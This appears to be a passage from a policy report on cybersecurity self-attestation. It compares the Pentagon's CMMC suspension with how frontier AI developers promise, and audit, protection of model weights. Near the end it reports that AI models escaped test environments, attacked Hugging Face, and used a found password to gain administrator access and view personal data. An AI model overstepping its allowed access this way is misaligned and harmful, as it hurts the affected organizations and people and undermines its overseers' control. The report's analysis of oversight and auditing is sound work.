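Contractors' comments fit this reading. The Pentagon asked the industry for its views, and internal summaries covered 997 of the responses, including 509 from the defense industry, according to Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, a security company's account of Federal News Network's reporting. Respondents often mentioned software licenses, specialized systems, documentation and uncertainty about what they had to protect. Some also objected to the price of outside assessments. Of these burdens, only the assessment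 fee depends on having an outside assessor, although a C3PAO may demand more documents than a firm would prepare for itself.

### Too few assessors

Davies also argued that the available assessors could not examine every firm that would need an assessment in time for November. By the end of March 2026, 15 months after official assessments began, the 103 authorized C3PAOs had issued 1,074 Level 2 certificates. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) cites experts who thought the program needed thousands of assessors to shorten waits and lower fees.

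The arithmetic supports her over the long term. If 80,000 firms hold CUI and each needs a certificate every three years, the 103 C3PAOs would have to carry out about 27,000 assessments a year, or roughly five a week each. By the end of March, 1.3 percent of the 80,000 firms had a certificate.

The case for stopping in November is weaker. The Cyber AB had explained in June that the requirement could start to appear in new solicitations on 10 November, and that not every contractor had to hold a certificate by then. Demand would have grown over several years as the Pentagon awarded and extended contracts. The 1,074 certificates are also a poor measure of assessors' capacity, because most contracts did not yet require one and many firms had no reason to hurry.

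The suspension may make the assessor shortage worse. C3PAOs hire and train people when they expect work, and the Pentagon has removed much of that work and set no date for its return. If the Pentagon restarts Phase 2, there may be fewer assessors than in 2026.

### Suppliers that leave

The Pentagon wanted more companies to make weapons and parts, and to make them faster. *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* (Ramish and Prince, 2026) reports that Davies, in her memorandum, called the program "structurally incompatible" with that aim. She said elsewhere that costs, the shortage of assessors and complicated timetables were forcing small firms to "opt out" of Pentagon contracts, according to MeriTalk's *DOD CMMC Task Force Seeks Industry Input on Cybersecurity Reforms* (2026). Duffey said the suspension would keep companies in the market "who would otherwise be forced out".

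Neither official said how many departures there had been when announcing the suspension. The claim is still plausible, since the Senate had heard of such exits as early as 2019 and some large customers had begun to insist on certificates before the Pentagon did. In April 2026 L3Harris Missile Solutions told its suppliers that, on programs where the Pentagon's contract required Level 2 certification, it would exclude those who did not qualify. It asked for proof by 30 July.

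A firm might leave defense work because of the cost of the assessment or the cost of the security itself. In the earlier example of a machine shop with 40 employees, the 110 requirements cost about $128,000 a year, and a certificate adds $35,000 a year by the Pentagon's estimate. Leaving smaller effects aside, a shop that earns $150,000 a year from defense work would stay if it had to pay only for security, but leave if it also had to pay the assessor. The suspension lets that shop stay while meeting the requirements. A shop that earns $100,000 would do better to leave with or without the assessment, unless it could keep the work without complying.

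The Pentagon might reasonably want to keep even the second shop, for instance if nobody else makes a certain valve. But it would then be accepting weak security to get the valve, and if the shop had reported a score of 88 or more, the official making the decision would not know the security was weak.

### The case for outside checks

The Cyber AB, which has a financial interest in third-party certification, told the Pentagon that CMMC's reliance on private firms was "the converse of bureaucracy". It supported changes to reduce unnecessary cost, duplicate paperwork and inconsistent interpretations, but wanted to keep outside verification.

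MITRE (2024) had similarly told the Pentagon that in-person, independent audits were "a fundamental necessity" for making sure contractors did what the DFARS clause required, citing intrusions since 2017. The Pentagon's own figures are stronger evidence of the need for audits. Government assessors had given contractors far lower scores than the contractors had given themselves, and many firms had cut their own scores once inspections became likely. Davies's suspension removed the prospect of inspection for most companies.

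According to industry reports cited by Fuentes and colleagues, C3PAOs also seem to have found export control violations that they were not looking for and the companies did not know about. Drawings of weapons parts are often subject to both cybersecurity and export control rules, so checking for violations of one can reveal violations of the other.

George Mason University's *CMMC Phase 2 Delay* (2026) says the threat "did not pause". On 4 August IEH Corporation, whose connectors go into Patriot and THAAD missile defenses, discovered that someone had used phishing to break into an employee's email account. The intruder could have read engineering documents and possibly export-controlled data, though IEH found no evidence that any had been taken. One break-in cannot show whether certification would have helped.

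The Pentagon adopted the CMMC program as a regulation after public comment, and federal law normally requires an agency to invite comment again before it changes such a rule in substance. Lawfare argues that the July memoranda cannot suspend the rule if they are only guidance. If they do change the rule, Lawfare argues, the Pentagon should first have asked for comments or claimed an exception for good cause, and it did neither.

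Many lawyers warned that contractors now ran a greater risk under the False Claims Act. Fuentes and colleagues reason that a C3PAO's report would have given a company written proof that it had checked its security, whereas an executive who signs an affirmation after a self-assessment must rely on the company's own records. The warning is sound advice for an executive about to sign, but the legal risk is a weak substitute for inspection, given that known settlements run at about four a year.

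### "Compliance doesn't equal security"

Davies answered the critics on 9 September at a security conference in Washington. "Compliance doesn't equal security," she said, calling compliance a check of where a company stands at one moment. She also said CMMC did not address how to make a production line resilient to attack. Two weeks earlier, at a Pentagon conference in Philadelphia, she had urged contractors to protect the controllers and workstations that run their factories.

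Both criticisms fit the way certification worked. Assessors visited every three years and examined factory machines only lightly. The rules for protecting CUI were not designed to prevent an attacker from shutting down a missile plant.

But a self-assessment also checks a contractor at one moment against the same 110 requirements, and the person doing it has a stake in the result. If CMMC's problem is that it measures paperwork at long intervals, the remedy would be to measure something better or to measure more often. Some security specialists interviewed for MeriTalk's *CMMC pause divides cyber experts on compliance future* (2026) wanted limited changes to outside assessment, while others wanted a shift toward measuring results. Results are hard to measure because a contractor with no known thefts may be secure, lucky or unaware of a theft.

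### The reform task force and its options

Davies gave a task force 60 days to review the whole program and then about two weeks to write its report. The task force's members came from the Pentagon's acquisition, intelligence, legal, public affairs and legislative offices, from her own office, and from the SBA and the White House, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026). She would not name the members but promised to make the report public.

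The task force asked the industry seven questions, with a deadline of 14 August. By Secureframe's count, five concerned cost and administrative burden. The notice said the answers would help to "definitively reduce compliance and cost burdens", as the SBA Office of Advocacy (2026) relayed to small businesses. One question asked whether self-assessments improve security in practice.

The Pentagon received more than 1,100 responses, totaling over 10,000 pages, and held listening sessions with more than 3,000 people. Davies said that over half of the respondents favored the hold and some degree of reform. That majority is modest, given that the notice invited complaints about cost and most of the firms that answered would save money from a pause. Some respondents also spoke for many others. *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* (Cummings, 2026) describes one such response, in which an association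 of universities asked for more flexible requirements and better access to the Pentagon's compliance experts.

Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported on 27 October that the task force had set out several short- and medium-term steps to address the program's long-standing problems. Hive Systems' summary of that report divides these steps roughly as follows.

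Steps to make expectations clearer:

- more consistent guidance for assessors
- better marking of CUI
- clearer explanations of which systems need protection.

Steps that could take longer:

- credit for work a company has already done under other security frameworks
- different deadlines for fixing certain gaps
- a move from Revision 2 of NIST SP 800-171 to Revision 3.

The task force also discussed restarting Phase 2 in a narrower form. The Pentagon had approved none of these options when Hive Systems described them on 30 October.

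The steps to clarify expectations would help honest firms under either system, because a company that knows which computers matter can assess itself more accurately and an assessor can finish sooner. Longer deadlines are riskier, because they could bring back the open-ended plans of action that CMMC had ended. A narrower Phase 2 might be the most useful option if the Pentagon chose firms by the sensitivity of what they hold. If 8,000 firms needed outside checks instead of 80,000, each existing C3PAO would do about 26 assessments a year. The Pentagon would first need to identify those 8,000, and its auditors had been asking it since 2019 for an accurate list of firms with CUI.

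### The November hearing

Small contractors raised the same problem on 18 November before a subcommittee of the House Small Business Committee. According to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*, Lyndon Lattie, whose company SmartCert has five people, said he had been quoted just under $200,000 to prepare for a Level 2 assessment, pay the assessor and make any necessary fixes. That is about a third of the SBA's estimate, but nearly $40,000 per person.

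Lattie wanted the Pentagon to "aim the bar at the information that matters", but he did not ask Congress to abolish certification. He said the task force had concluded that clearer marking of CUI offered the best chance of reducing the number of companies that face these costs. In their August comments, several industry groups had also named unclear marking as a leading cause of cost. Prime contractors who are unsure what is sensitive tend to demand full protection from every supplier, including some that will never see CUI.

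Allison Giddens, co-owner of a precision manufacturer in Georgia, explained why a supplier cannot always solve this by sharing less. Her company sends parts out for specialized work such as heat treatment, and the firms that do it need the engineering drawing. Blacking out the sensitive portions would remove details they need to do the job. If a heat-treatment shop cannot meet the 110 requirements, she has to find another or give up the part. She asked that subcontractors be able to put questions about marking directly to the government and get an answer by a fixed deadline.

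Lattie and another witness, Dave Dimlich, proposed secure online workspaces where small suppliers could handle drawings without building their own protected networks. Giddens thought the workspaces would limit what companies keep after bidding, but machinists would still need some drawings on paper. The Pentagon already had a small pilot of a similar service.

### How contractors and their customers reacted

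The suspension's timing surprised the industry, although contractors had complained about the cost for years, according to Washington Technology's *CMMC suspension caught industry off guard, but the reasons did not* (2026). Several large contractors told their suppliers not to slow down. Elbit Systems of America called the pause an opportunity for suppliers to strengthen their security and told them to check with their buyer before canceling an assessment. RTX told suppliers to keep meeting the security terms of their contracts until it formally changed them.

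A prime contractor can still demand a certificate for its own reasons, and Duffey's instructions did not forbid it. Lockheed Martin took a softer approach eleven days before the suspension, when it began giving suppliers with Level 2 status a favorable rating and exempting them from a risk questionnaire. It accepts Level 2 status based on either self-assessment or certification, so a supplier with an inflated score can also skip the questionnaire.

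The assessment company Redspin surveyed contractors in the summer of 2026. In MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*, the results look encouraging for supporters of certification:

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Already certified at Level 2 or still working toward certification | 78.2% of respondents |
| Delayed certification or slowed down significantly | 21.9% of respondents |
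| Paused spending on certification | 20.3% of respondents |
| Had heard nothing from their prime contractor about the suspension | 76.6% of subcontractors |
| Were relaxing Phase 2 requirements for their subcontractors | 23.3% of prime contractors |
| Were still deciding whether to do so | 39.5% of prime contractors |

Redspin sells assessments, and firms that care about certification are more likely to answer its survey. The sample may also have been small, since most of the published percentages are consistent with 64 respondents. Redspin gathered the figures within weeks of the announcement, when many firms had already spent most of the money for certification. A better test will be how many firms renew a certificate that no Pentagon contract requires.

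Three-quarters of Redspin's respondents saw value in Level 2 beyond eligibility for contracts, and most of them cited independent validation. A voluntary certificate can help a buyer distinguish careful suppliers from careless ones. But the suppliers least likely to pass are also the least likely to apply, so the Pentagon learns nothing from voluntary certification about the firms it has most reason to worry about.

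### Congress and the civilian agencies

Members of Congress made modest proposals to help with the cost of certification. On 22 July the House passed its version of the annual defense authorization bill, which would require a Pentagon briefing on how CMMC affects small businesses. The Senate's version would create grants of up to $100,000, starting by July 2027, for small firms and newcomers to pay for Level 2 assessments. The $50 million total would cover 500 firms at the maximum grant. The Senate bill stalled in a procedural vote on 14 July, and neither bill had become law by late August. Fuentes and colleagues suggested that Congress might drop the grants now that the Pentagon no longer required the assessments.

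Civilian agencies are also moving toward self-attestation. On 23 June the FAR Council issued a new version of its proposed rule on CUI, which would extend security requirements to nearly all federal contractors. Companies would attest to their own compliance, and agencies would check it through ordinary contract administration, with no outside or government assessment. The council hopes to finish the rule by the end of 2026. The proposal uses Revision 3 of the NIST standard, while the Pentagon's contracts still require Revision 2. A company that works for both could have to meet both revisions.

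## What AI developers promise about security, and who checks

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, also hold files that a thief can copy without removing the original. The most valuable are a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who copies them can run the model and remove the developer's restrictions on its use. By late 2026 developers had promised to protect their weights, in commitments to the White House, in their own policies and in documents that state law requires. They usually decided for themselves how much protection was enough.

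| Promise or rule | Who sets the security standard | Who declares compliance | Who must check the security of weights | Penalty for a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | The company, within a general promise | The company | Nobody | None set |
| Anthropic's own policy | Anthropic | Anthropic | Nobody outside the company | None set |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | The developer | The developer | Nobody | Up to $1 million per violation |
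| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer | The developer | Nobody | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Illinois' SB 315, from January 2027 | The developer | The developer | From 2028 an independent auditor, using the developer's own framework | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| EU AI Act, enforced since August 2026 | The developer, under a general legal duty | The developer | Nobody routinely, though the European Commission can investigate | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

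Even where the table shows no set penalty, a developer that makes a false public claim could still face a case under the general laws against deceiving consumers or investors.

### RAND's five security levels

The usual yardstick comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research institute RAND. In it, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues classify a developer's defenses by the strongest attacker they could probably stop:

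- Level 1: amateurs
- Level 2: professional hackers who take easy opportunities
- Level 3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders
- Level 4: the standard operations of the most capable state hacking organizations
- Level 5: the top-priority operations of those same organizations.

The report identifies 38 distinct attack methods and estimates which attackers could use each, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The report also recommends preliminary benchmarks for each security level.

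A RAND level is a claim about which attackers a developer would stop, unlike the 110 requirements for defense contractors. A developer could adopt every recommended measure and still be wrong about which attackers it would stop. To test a claim of level 3, someone would have to attack the way a crime syndicate or a dishonest employee would. At the highest level, the tester would have to imitate a state's top-priority operation, which hardly any private firm could do.

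A system's security level can also fall while its defenses stay the same. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal for a national effort to reach the highest level, Nevo warns that AI models will increasingly help attackers with few resources. A system that stopped crime syndicates in 2024 may not stop them in 2027.

Researchers have begun to turn the top level into a detailed standard. The first revision of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) covers AI data centers and aims for requirements that reduce researchers' productivity as little as possible. But developers sometimes still keep weights outside data centers, on researchers' own hardware and laptops, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI. The speaker expected this to become less common.

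### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. One commitment was to protect unreleased model weights through cybersecurity, safeguards against insider threats and limits on staff access. The White House created no way to monitor whether the companies kept the commitments.

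*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that companies had kept their commitments. For the security of model weights, a company could earn one point each for its cybersecurity practices, a program to detect insider threats, and limiting access to staff who needed it. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, including Meta, Nvidia and Apple. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft earned two points each, and Google and Amazon earned one each.

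Together the companies earned 8 of 48 possible points, or 17 percent, their worst result on any of the eight commitments. (The study also gives an average of 22.9 percent, but that figure does not fit the scores of the individual companies.)

A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. A company may protect its weights well but not describe its defenses because the details could help a thief. Some of the 16 companies also hardly develop models of their own. Still, for each of the three tests, at least one company disclosed enough to pass, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much risk. The scores are a fair measure of openness, but not of how well each company protects its weights.

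### Anthropic's standard and how it changed

Of the 16 companies, only Anthropic described an insider program as part of its security standard. The company reduced the range of insiders the standard covered less than five months after the study's cutoff date.

The standard belongs to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company first published in September 2023. The policy tied stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. One tier, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), included measures against the theft of weights. In October 2024 Anthropic published a non-binding description of the controls it planned:

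- More than one person would have to approve access to weights, and the access would be temporary.
- Researchers would work with tools that gave them no direct access to weights.
- The company would plant fake weights as bait, so that anyone who opened them would give themselves away.
- Outside specialists would try to break in, including by acting as insiders.

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard had always excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders, a change it describes as minor in its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). It brought ASL-3 into use the same month with its model Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025).

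Anthropic narrowed the security standard it had to meet, excluding skilled insiders, in the same month it first put the standard into use. It announced the change openly, and a developer can honestly conclude that it cannot yet stop a skilled insider. But RAND's level 3 includes insider threats, so the exclusion matters to anyone comparing the two scales.

A larger change followed in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the old policy had defined the safeguards required at each level of capability, and that Anthropic had committed to pausing if it could not provide them. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since 8 July separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

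Anthropic includes RAND's level 4 only in its industry-wide recommendations, which it says it cannot commit to on its own. It thinks developers would probably need roughly that level for models that could replace scarce experts in designing new chemical or biological weapons, or that could automate AI research. For its own models with the weapons capability, Anthropic plans protection at least as strong as ASL-3. For those that could automate AI research, it plans to monitor its internal development closely and complete ambitious security research projects.

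Anthropic argues that total risk depends on every developer, and that if the careful ones pause development to improve their safeguards, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. This argument has some force for model weights, since a thief who fails at one company can try a less protected rival. But better security also protects a developer's own property, so each developer has a reason to improve it whatever its rivals do.

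Anthropic's two main competitors have kept similar flexibility. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind recommended security levels based on RAND's, but said its adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted something similar. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 let the company adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

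The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's new policy mainly requires the company to make a good argument that its models are safe. "They decide what is a good argument," he writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. On security, his objection is strongest where the policy sets no measurable target.

### Goals that the company grades itself

Anthropic sets more specific goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. It aims to make "a strong majority" of the security improvements it lists by 1 July 2027. In October 2026 it added the physical security of data centers because it was building more of its own. The public roadmap omits some details that could help attackers, but the company's full-time staff and board can read the full version.

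Anthropic has already graded some of its earlier goals. One was a small-scale trial of how its work would run under extreme security, with isolated networks and matching physical controls. In May 2026 it moved the deadline for the first phase from May to September to put staff on more urgent security work. In October it reported in *Previous goals* that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" but had not focused on the physical controls.

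A second project produced a prototype that checks whether a model's answers come from a specific set of weights, which would make it harder for an intruder to alter a model unnoticed. Anthropic judged that it had broadly achieved this goal.

These entries are useful because Anthropic admits what it left undone, but outsiders have no practical way to confirm what it says it did. Anthropic also says it cannot promise "a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". That is reasonable, but it makes the commitment closer to a list of efforts than to a RAND level.

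There is better evidence that Anthropic takes theft seriously. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, the company delayed the first stage of training a new frontier model by more than a month to strengthen its protection of weights and other intellectual property. It warned that such pauses could cost it revenue and put it behind competitors. A delay that risky is hard to explain as public relations, though it does not show that the improved safeguards work.

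Anthropic disclosed the delay in October 2026, in the registration filing for its planned initial public offering. Statements there carry more legal risk than a policy on a website, because investors can sue over material falsehoods. But a company can reduce that risk by warning of everything that might go wrong. Anthropic told investors that state-backed hackers or its own employees might gain access to its models, and that spies might apply for jobs under false names, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

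On 30 November the company also postponed a frontier model's release by six weeks. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the company wanted stronger safeguards against unauthorized hacking, and that chief executive Dario Amodei might extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January.

### What state and European law adds

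California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, made part of this self-regulation a legal duty. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer keeps insiders and outsiders from altering or transferring unreleased weights (Mayer Brown, 2025).

The law sets no minimum level of protection. A developer whose practices would stop only opportunistic hackers could comply just as well as one prepared for attacks by government agencies, as long as it described its practices and followed them. Developers can also redact the published documents to protect trade secrets and cybersecurity, as ZwillGen notes, and the passages on model weights are obvious candidates for redaction.

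SB 53 makes lying riskier by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about whether a developer follows its framework, with an exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which goes to the state, so the law offers no equivalent of the reward a relator can win under the False Claims Act. It does protect whistleblowers, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

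New York's RAISE Act, as amended, and Illinois' SB 315 use the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois also requires an annual independent audit of frontier developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. This requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. Latham & Watkins (2026) found no comparable requirement in California or New York law. Two California bills introduced in 2025 addressed outside checks. SB 813 proposed private bodies that would certify developers, and AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors.

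According to a summary by the software reseller Carahsoft, the Illinois auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. The developer still hires the auditor, as a defense contractor hires its C3PAO.

Illinois's law requires "an independent audit of compliance" (DLA Piper, 2026). The auditor examines compliance with the law's requirements for frameworks (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). Cooley (2026) sees a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work as intended.

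How much an auditor can check will depend on how specific the framework is. If the framework says two people must approve every access to weights, an auditor can compare the access logs with the approvals, but a promise to follow industry best practice leaves very little to test. The law therefore gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep the framework vague. A developer could also lower its standard before an audit, though it would have to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

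Even the higher Illinois penalty of $3 million would be 0.6 percent of annual revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold, and much less for the largest companies.

The European Union can impose heavier fines. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to provide adequate cybersecurity for those models and their physical infrastructure. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Signatories set their own security goal by naming the attackers they intend to stop. These must include insiders and non-state outside attackers.

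Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers and fine them, including for misleading answers. A fine of 3 percent of annual revenue would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue, or 200 times the higher Illinois penalty of $3 million. A developer therefore risks more by misleading the Commission than by misleading Illinois, but the Commission has to suspect a problem before it will ask detailed questions.

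### The September 2026 pledges

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, as the Associated Press indicated in its headline, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). A company that broke it would face embarrassment but no legal penalty under the accord itself.

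Earlier that month, Anthropic had made the more unusual promise to embed independent evaluators within the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. In its roadmap, Anthropic says the evaluators will get deeper access to models and internal information than outsiders normally have. It set itself a 15 December deadline to publish a proposal on how governments could support such access, including how to fund evaluators and protect their independence.

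In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the share-sale filing that Anthropic would go ahead with the evaluators whatever its rivals did, but would take its other proposed steps to slow development only as part of an industry-wide effort.

Someone who works inside a company every day can notice problems that a yearly visitor would miss. But experts in model behavior may know little about protecting a data center, and Anthropic's roadmap does not say that the evaluators will test the security of weights.

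### Audits of security and audits of paperwork

Most of these outside checks concern documents, procedures or the models themselves. Few involve trying to get at the weights.

| Check | What the outsider examines | Does it test the protection of weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's yearly compliance review | Whether the company followed its own procedures | No |
| Outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports | The company's evidence and reasoning about risk | Not directly |
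| Illinois audit, from 2028 | Whether the developer complies with its framework | Only where the framework contains a testable promise |
| Embedded evaluators | Models and internal information | Not specified |
| Simulated attacks by hired specialists | Whether they can break in | Yes, if the company lets them try |

Anthropic says its yearly review will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A company could follow every procedure for approving a security assessment and still approve one that was wrong.

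The review of Risk Reports goes further. Anthropic publishes these assessments of its models every three to six months. The policy bars reviewers with a financial interest in Anthropic and requires approval from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. Reviewers see a nearly unredacted report, can challenge its reasoning, and may publish criticism if they keep confidential information secret. But Anthropic must commission a review only if the trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits important information. The policy also does not require reviewers to inspect the network.

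Simulated attacks come closest to a security audit, and they can expose weaknesses in places that a framework never mentions. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #192*, specialists in such attacks got into Anthropic's staff Slack workspace in October 2026 by exploiting flaws in other companies' software. Staff messages are not model weights, but they can help an intruder find out who has access to the weights. An auditor checking Anthropic against its own framework might well have missed a flaw in a supplier's product.

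Mowshowitz also reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested how well OpenAI monitors the AI agents it uses internally. He concluded that there was "more work left to do". None of the state laws requires developers to commission tests like these or publish the results.

### Late disclosures and statements that proved wrong

None of the disclosure problems that have become public involve stolen weights, but this is only weak evidence that the weights are safe, since a developer may not notice a theft.

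OpenAI is the clearest case of late disclosure. Early in 2023 a hacker got into its internal messaging system and took details of its technology from employees' discussions. OpenAI told its staff and board that April but did not tell the public, reasoning that no customer information was involved. *The New York Times* revealed the intrusion in July 2024 and reported that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. A year before that report, OpenAI had promised the White House that it would protect its model weights, but the promise did not require it to report a break-in.

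On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous attack on its systems. Days later OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried out the attack (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). The short delay does not suggest concealment, but OpenAI may not have known what its models had done until someone else raised the alarm, which would be more worrying. From January 2027 Illinois will require developers to report incidents within 72 hours, but that period, like the Pentagon's, begins only once the developer knows of the incident.

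Anthropic's share-sale filing describes similar incidents, in which four models reached real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, in sessions lasting between 10 and 34 hours. One model found a stored password, gained administrator access to another organization's system and viewed an individual's personal data, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause* (2026). The newspaper calls these incidents previously undisclosed, but the filing may mostly have added detail, because Hiscott and Hendrycks had already reported in early August that Anthropic's models had escaped from tests and broken into companies.

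Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected and found no sign that the models were trying to evade human oversight. The incident happened because an outside testing partner had left internet access on, although the test instructions called for it to be off. A reviewer who relied on the instructions would have wrongly concluded that the test environment was isolated, when trying to open a web page from inside it would have revealed the mistake.

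## What the defense record predicts for AI developers

Defense contractors and frontier AI developers both hold files that foreign governments want, and both describe their own cybersecurity to people who cannot inspect it. Contractors' descriptions often turned out to be wrong. Their record helps predict whether AI developers' descriptions are accurate only where the same causes apply.

### Where the two industries are alike

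Customers and governments cannot see how well a developer protects its weights, just as a contracting officer could not see the security practices behind a contractor's score. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside checks on developers, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that careful developers bear higher costs while less cautious ones "can make similar claims at lower expense". Some small manufacturers made the same complaint in 2019, saying that competitors who lied about compliance were still winning Pentagon work.

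Much of the harm from the theft of an AI model also falls on people other than its developer. If a thief uses a stolen model to attack a power company, the company and its customers bear the damage, and the developer can still sell the model.

Developers also judge their own security while racing one another to release models. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow reviews or approve models early to meet launch dates. Contractors had a comparable reason to score themselves generously, because from November 2025 they could lose a contract if their self-assessed score was below 88.

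### Where they differ

Perhaps 80,000 firms hold the Pentagon's sensitive data, but only a handful train frontier models. Even annual visits to all 16 companies that signed the White House commitments would equal only 15 percent of the 110 on-site assessments a year that the Pentagon planned for its own team in 2020. An examination of a frontier developer would take longer and need rarer skills, but a government could check every developer, which it could never do with contractors.

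Frontier developers can also afford the 110 requirements. A large firm spends roughly $610,000 a year on them, or about 0.1 percent of revenue for a developer with $500 million in sales. A developer that lacks multifactor authentication therefore cannot cite cost as the reason, as a machine shop might. Defenses against the most capable state attackers would cost far more and could slow researchers' work.

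A third difference is that stolen weights are the developer's own valuable property, whereas the theft of a missile drawing mainly hurts the armed forces. But the developer's loss depends on who the thief is. Suppose a company expects to earn $2 billion from its newest model before a better one replaces it. A competitor that steals the weights and sells a cheap copy might take half of that. An intelligence service that uses the model in secret takes no customers, so the developer might spend only $50 million on investigation and repairs.

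A security program that cut the yearly chance of each theft by two percentage points would save the developer $20 million a year on the competitor and $1 million on the intelligence service. These are invented numbers, but the imbalance is real. A developer that counts only its own losses has good reason to guard against commercial theft and much less reason to pay for protection against a state that would use the model quietly. (A developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download has no secret weights to protect.)

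Finally, developers have no detailed standard like the one contractors had. NIST wrote SP 800-171 to protect sensitive data on contractors' ordinary networks, not to stop the best state hackers. CMMC's Level 3 came closer to doing that, but the Pentagon suspended it before it could be required in most contracts. RAND's benchmarks and the draft standard for RAND's top level do address those hackers, but no state law requires developers to meet either.

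Without a standard, it is harder to prove that a claim is false. MORSECORP reported a score of 104 when a consultant had calculated −142, and the conflict was obvious. An AI developer that promises "strong safeguards" gives no number that an assessor could contradict.

### What a false promise could cost

The False Claims Act, which produced nearly all the public evidence about individual contractors, covers only false claims for government money. A developer that exaggerates its security to ordinary customers does not violate the act, but one that sells to a federal agency can if it breaks a material security term or lies to win the contract. The Illumina settlement over gene-sequencing systems shows that the Justice Department will use the act against suppliers of technology outside defense.

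A Pentagon contract does not necessarily require an AI developer to protect its model weights. The DFARS clause protects only information connected to the contract, which probably excludes a model that the company trained for the general market. The contract would need a separate term to cover those weights.

| Law | False statements covered | Who can bring a case | Reward for an insider |
|---|---|---|---|
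| False Claims Act | Those connected to federal payments | The Justice Department or a relator | 15 to 30 percent of the recovery |
| California's SB 53 | Those about following the developer's own framework | The state attorney general | None |
| Securities law | Those that mislead investors | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or investors | 10 to 30 percent of larger penalties the SEC collects |
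| Consumer-protection law | Those that mislead customers | Mainly the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general | Usually none |

Securities law could produce the largest claims once a developer sells shares to the public. But investors normally sue after a share price falls, so a false statement about the security of model weights might go unpunished until a theft became public. Consumer law is a poorer fit because customers whose own data stayed safe would have trouble showing that the theft of a model had harmed them.

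State AI laws cover the right statements, but their penalties are small. Their whistleblower protections may save an employee's job, and Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Illinois added stronger duties on internal whistleblower reporting. But the laws don't pay whistleblowers, whereas ILC's former cybersecurity director received $2.35 million for bringing his case.

The SEC offers informants a financial incentive to report. In a 2024 letter to the agency, OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company's agreements made staff waive whistleblower compensation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI whistleblowers call for SEC probe into NDAs*. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make legally protected disclosures and that it had changed its exit paperwork.

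Disclosing security gaps would also protect a developer, as it protects a contractor. Anthropic says publicly that its ASL-3 security standard does not cover threats from sophisticated insiders. A federal agency that bought Anthropic's models knowing this would find it hard to argue later that the gap was material.

### Section 1513 and the Pentagon's AI suppliers

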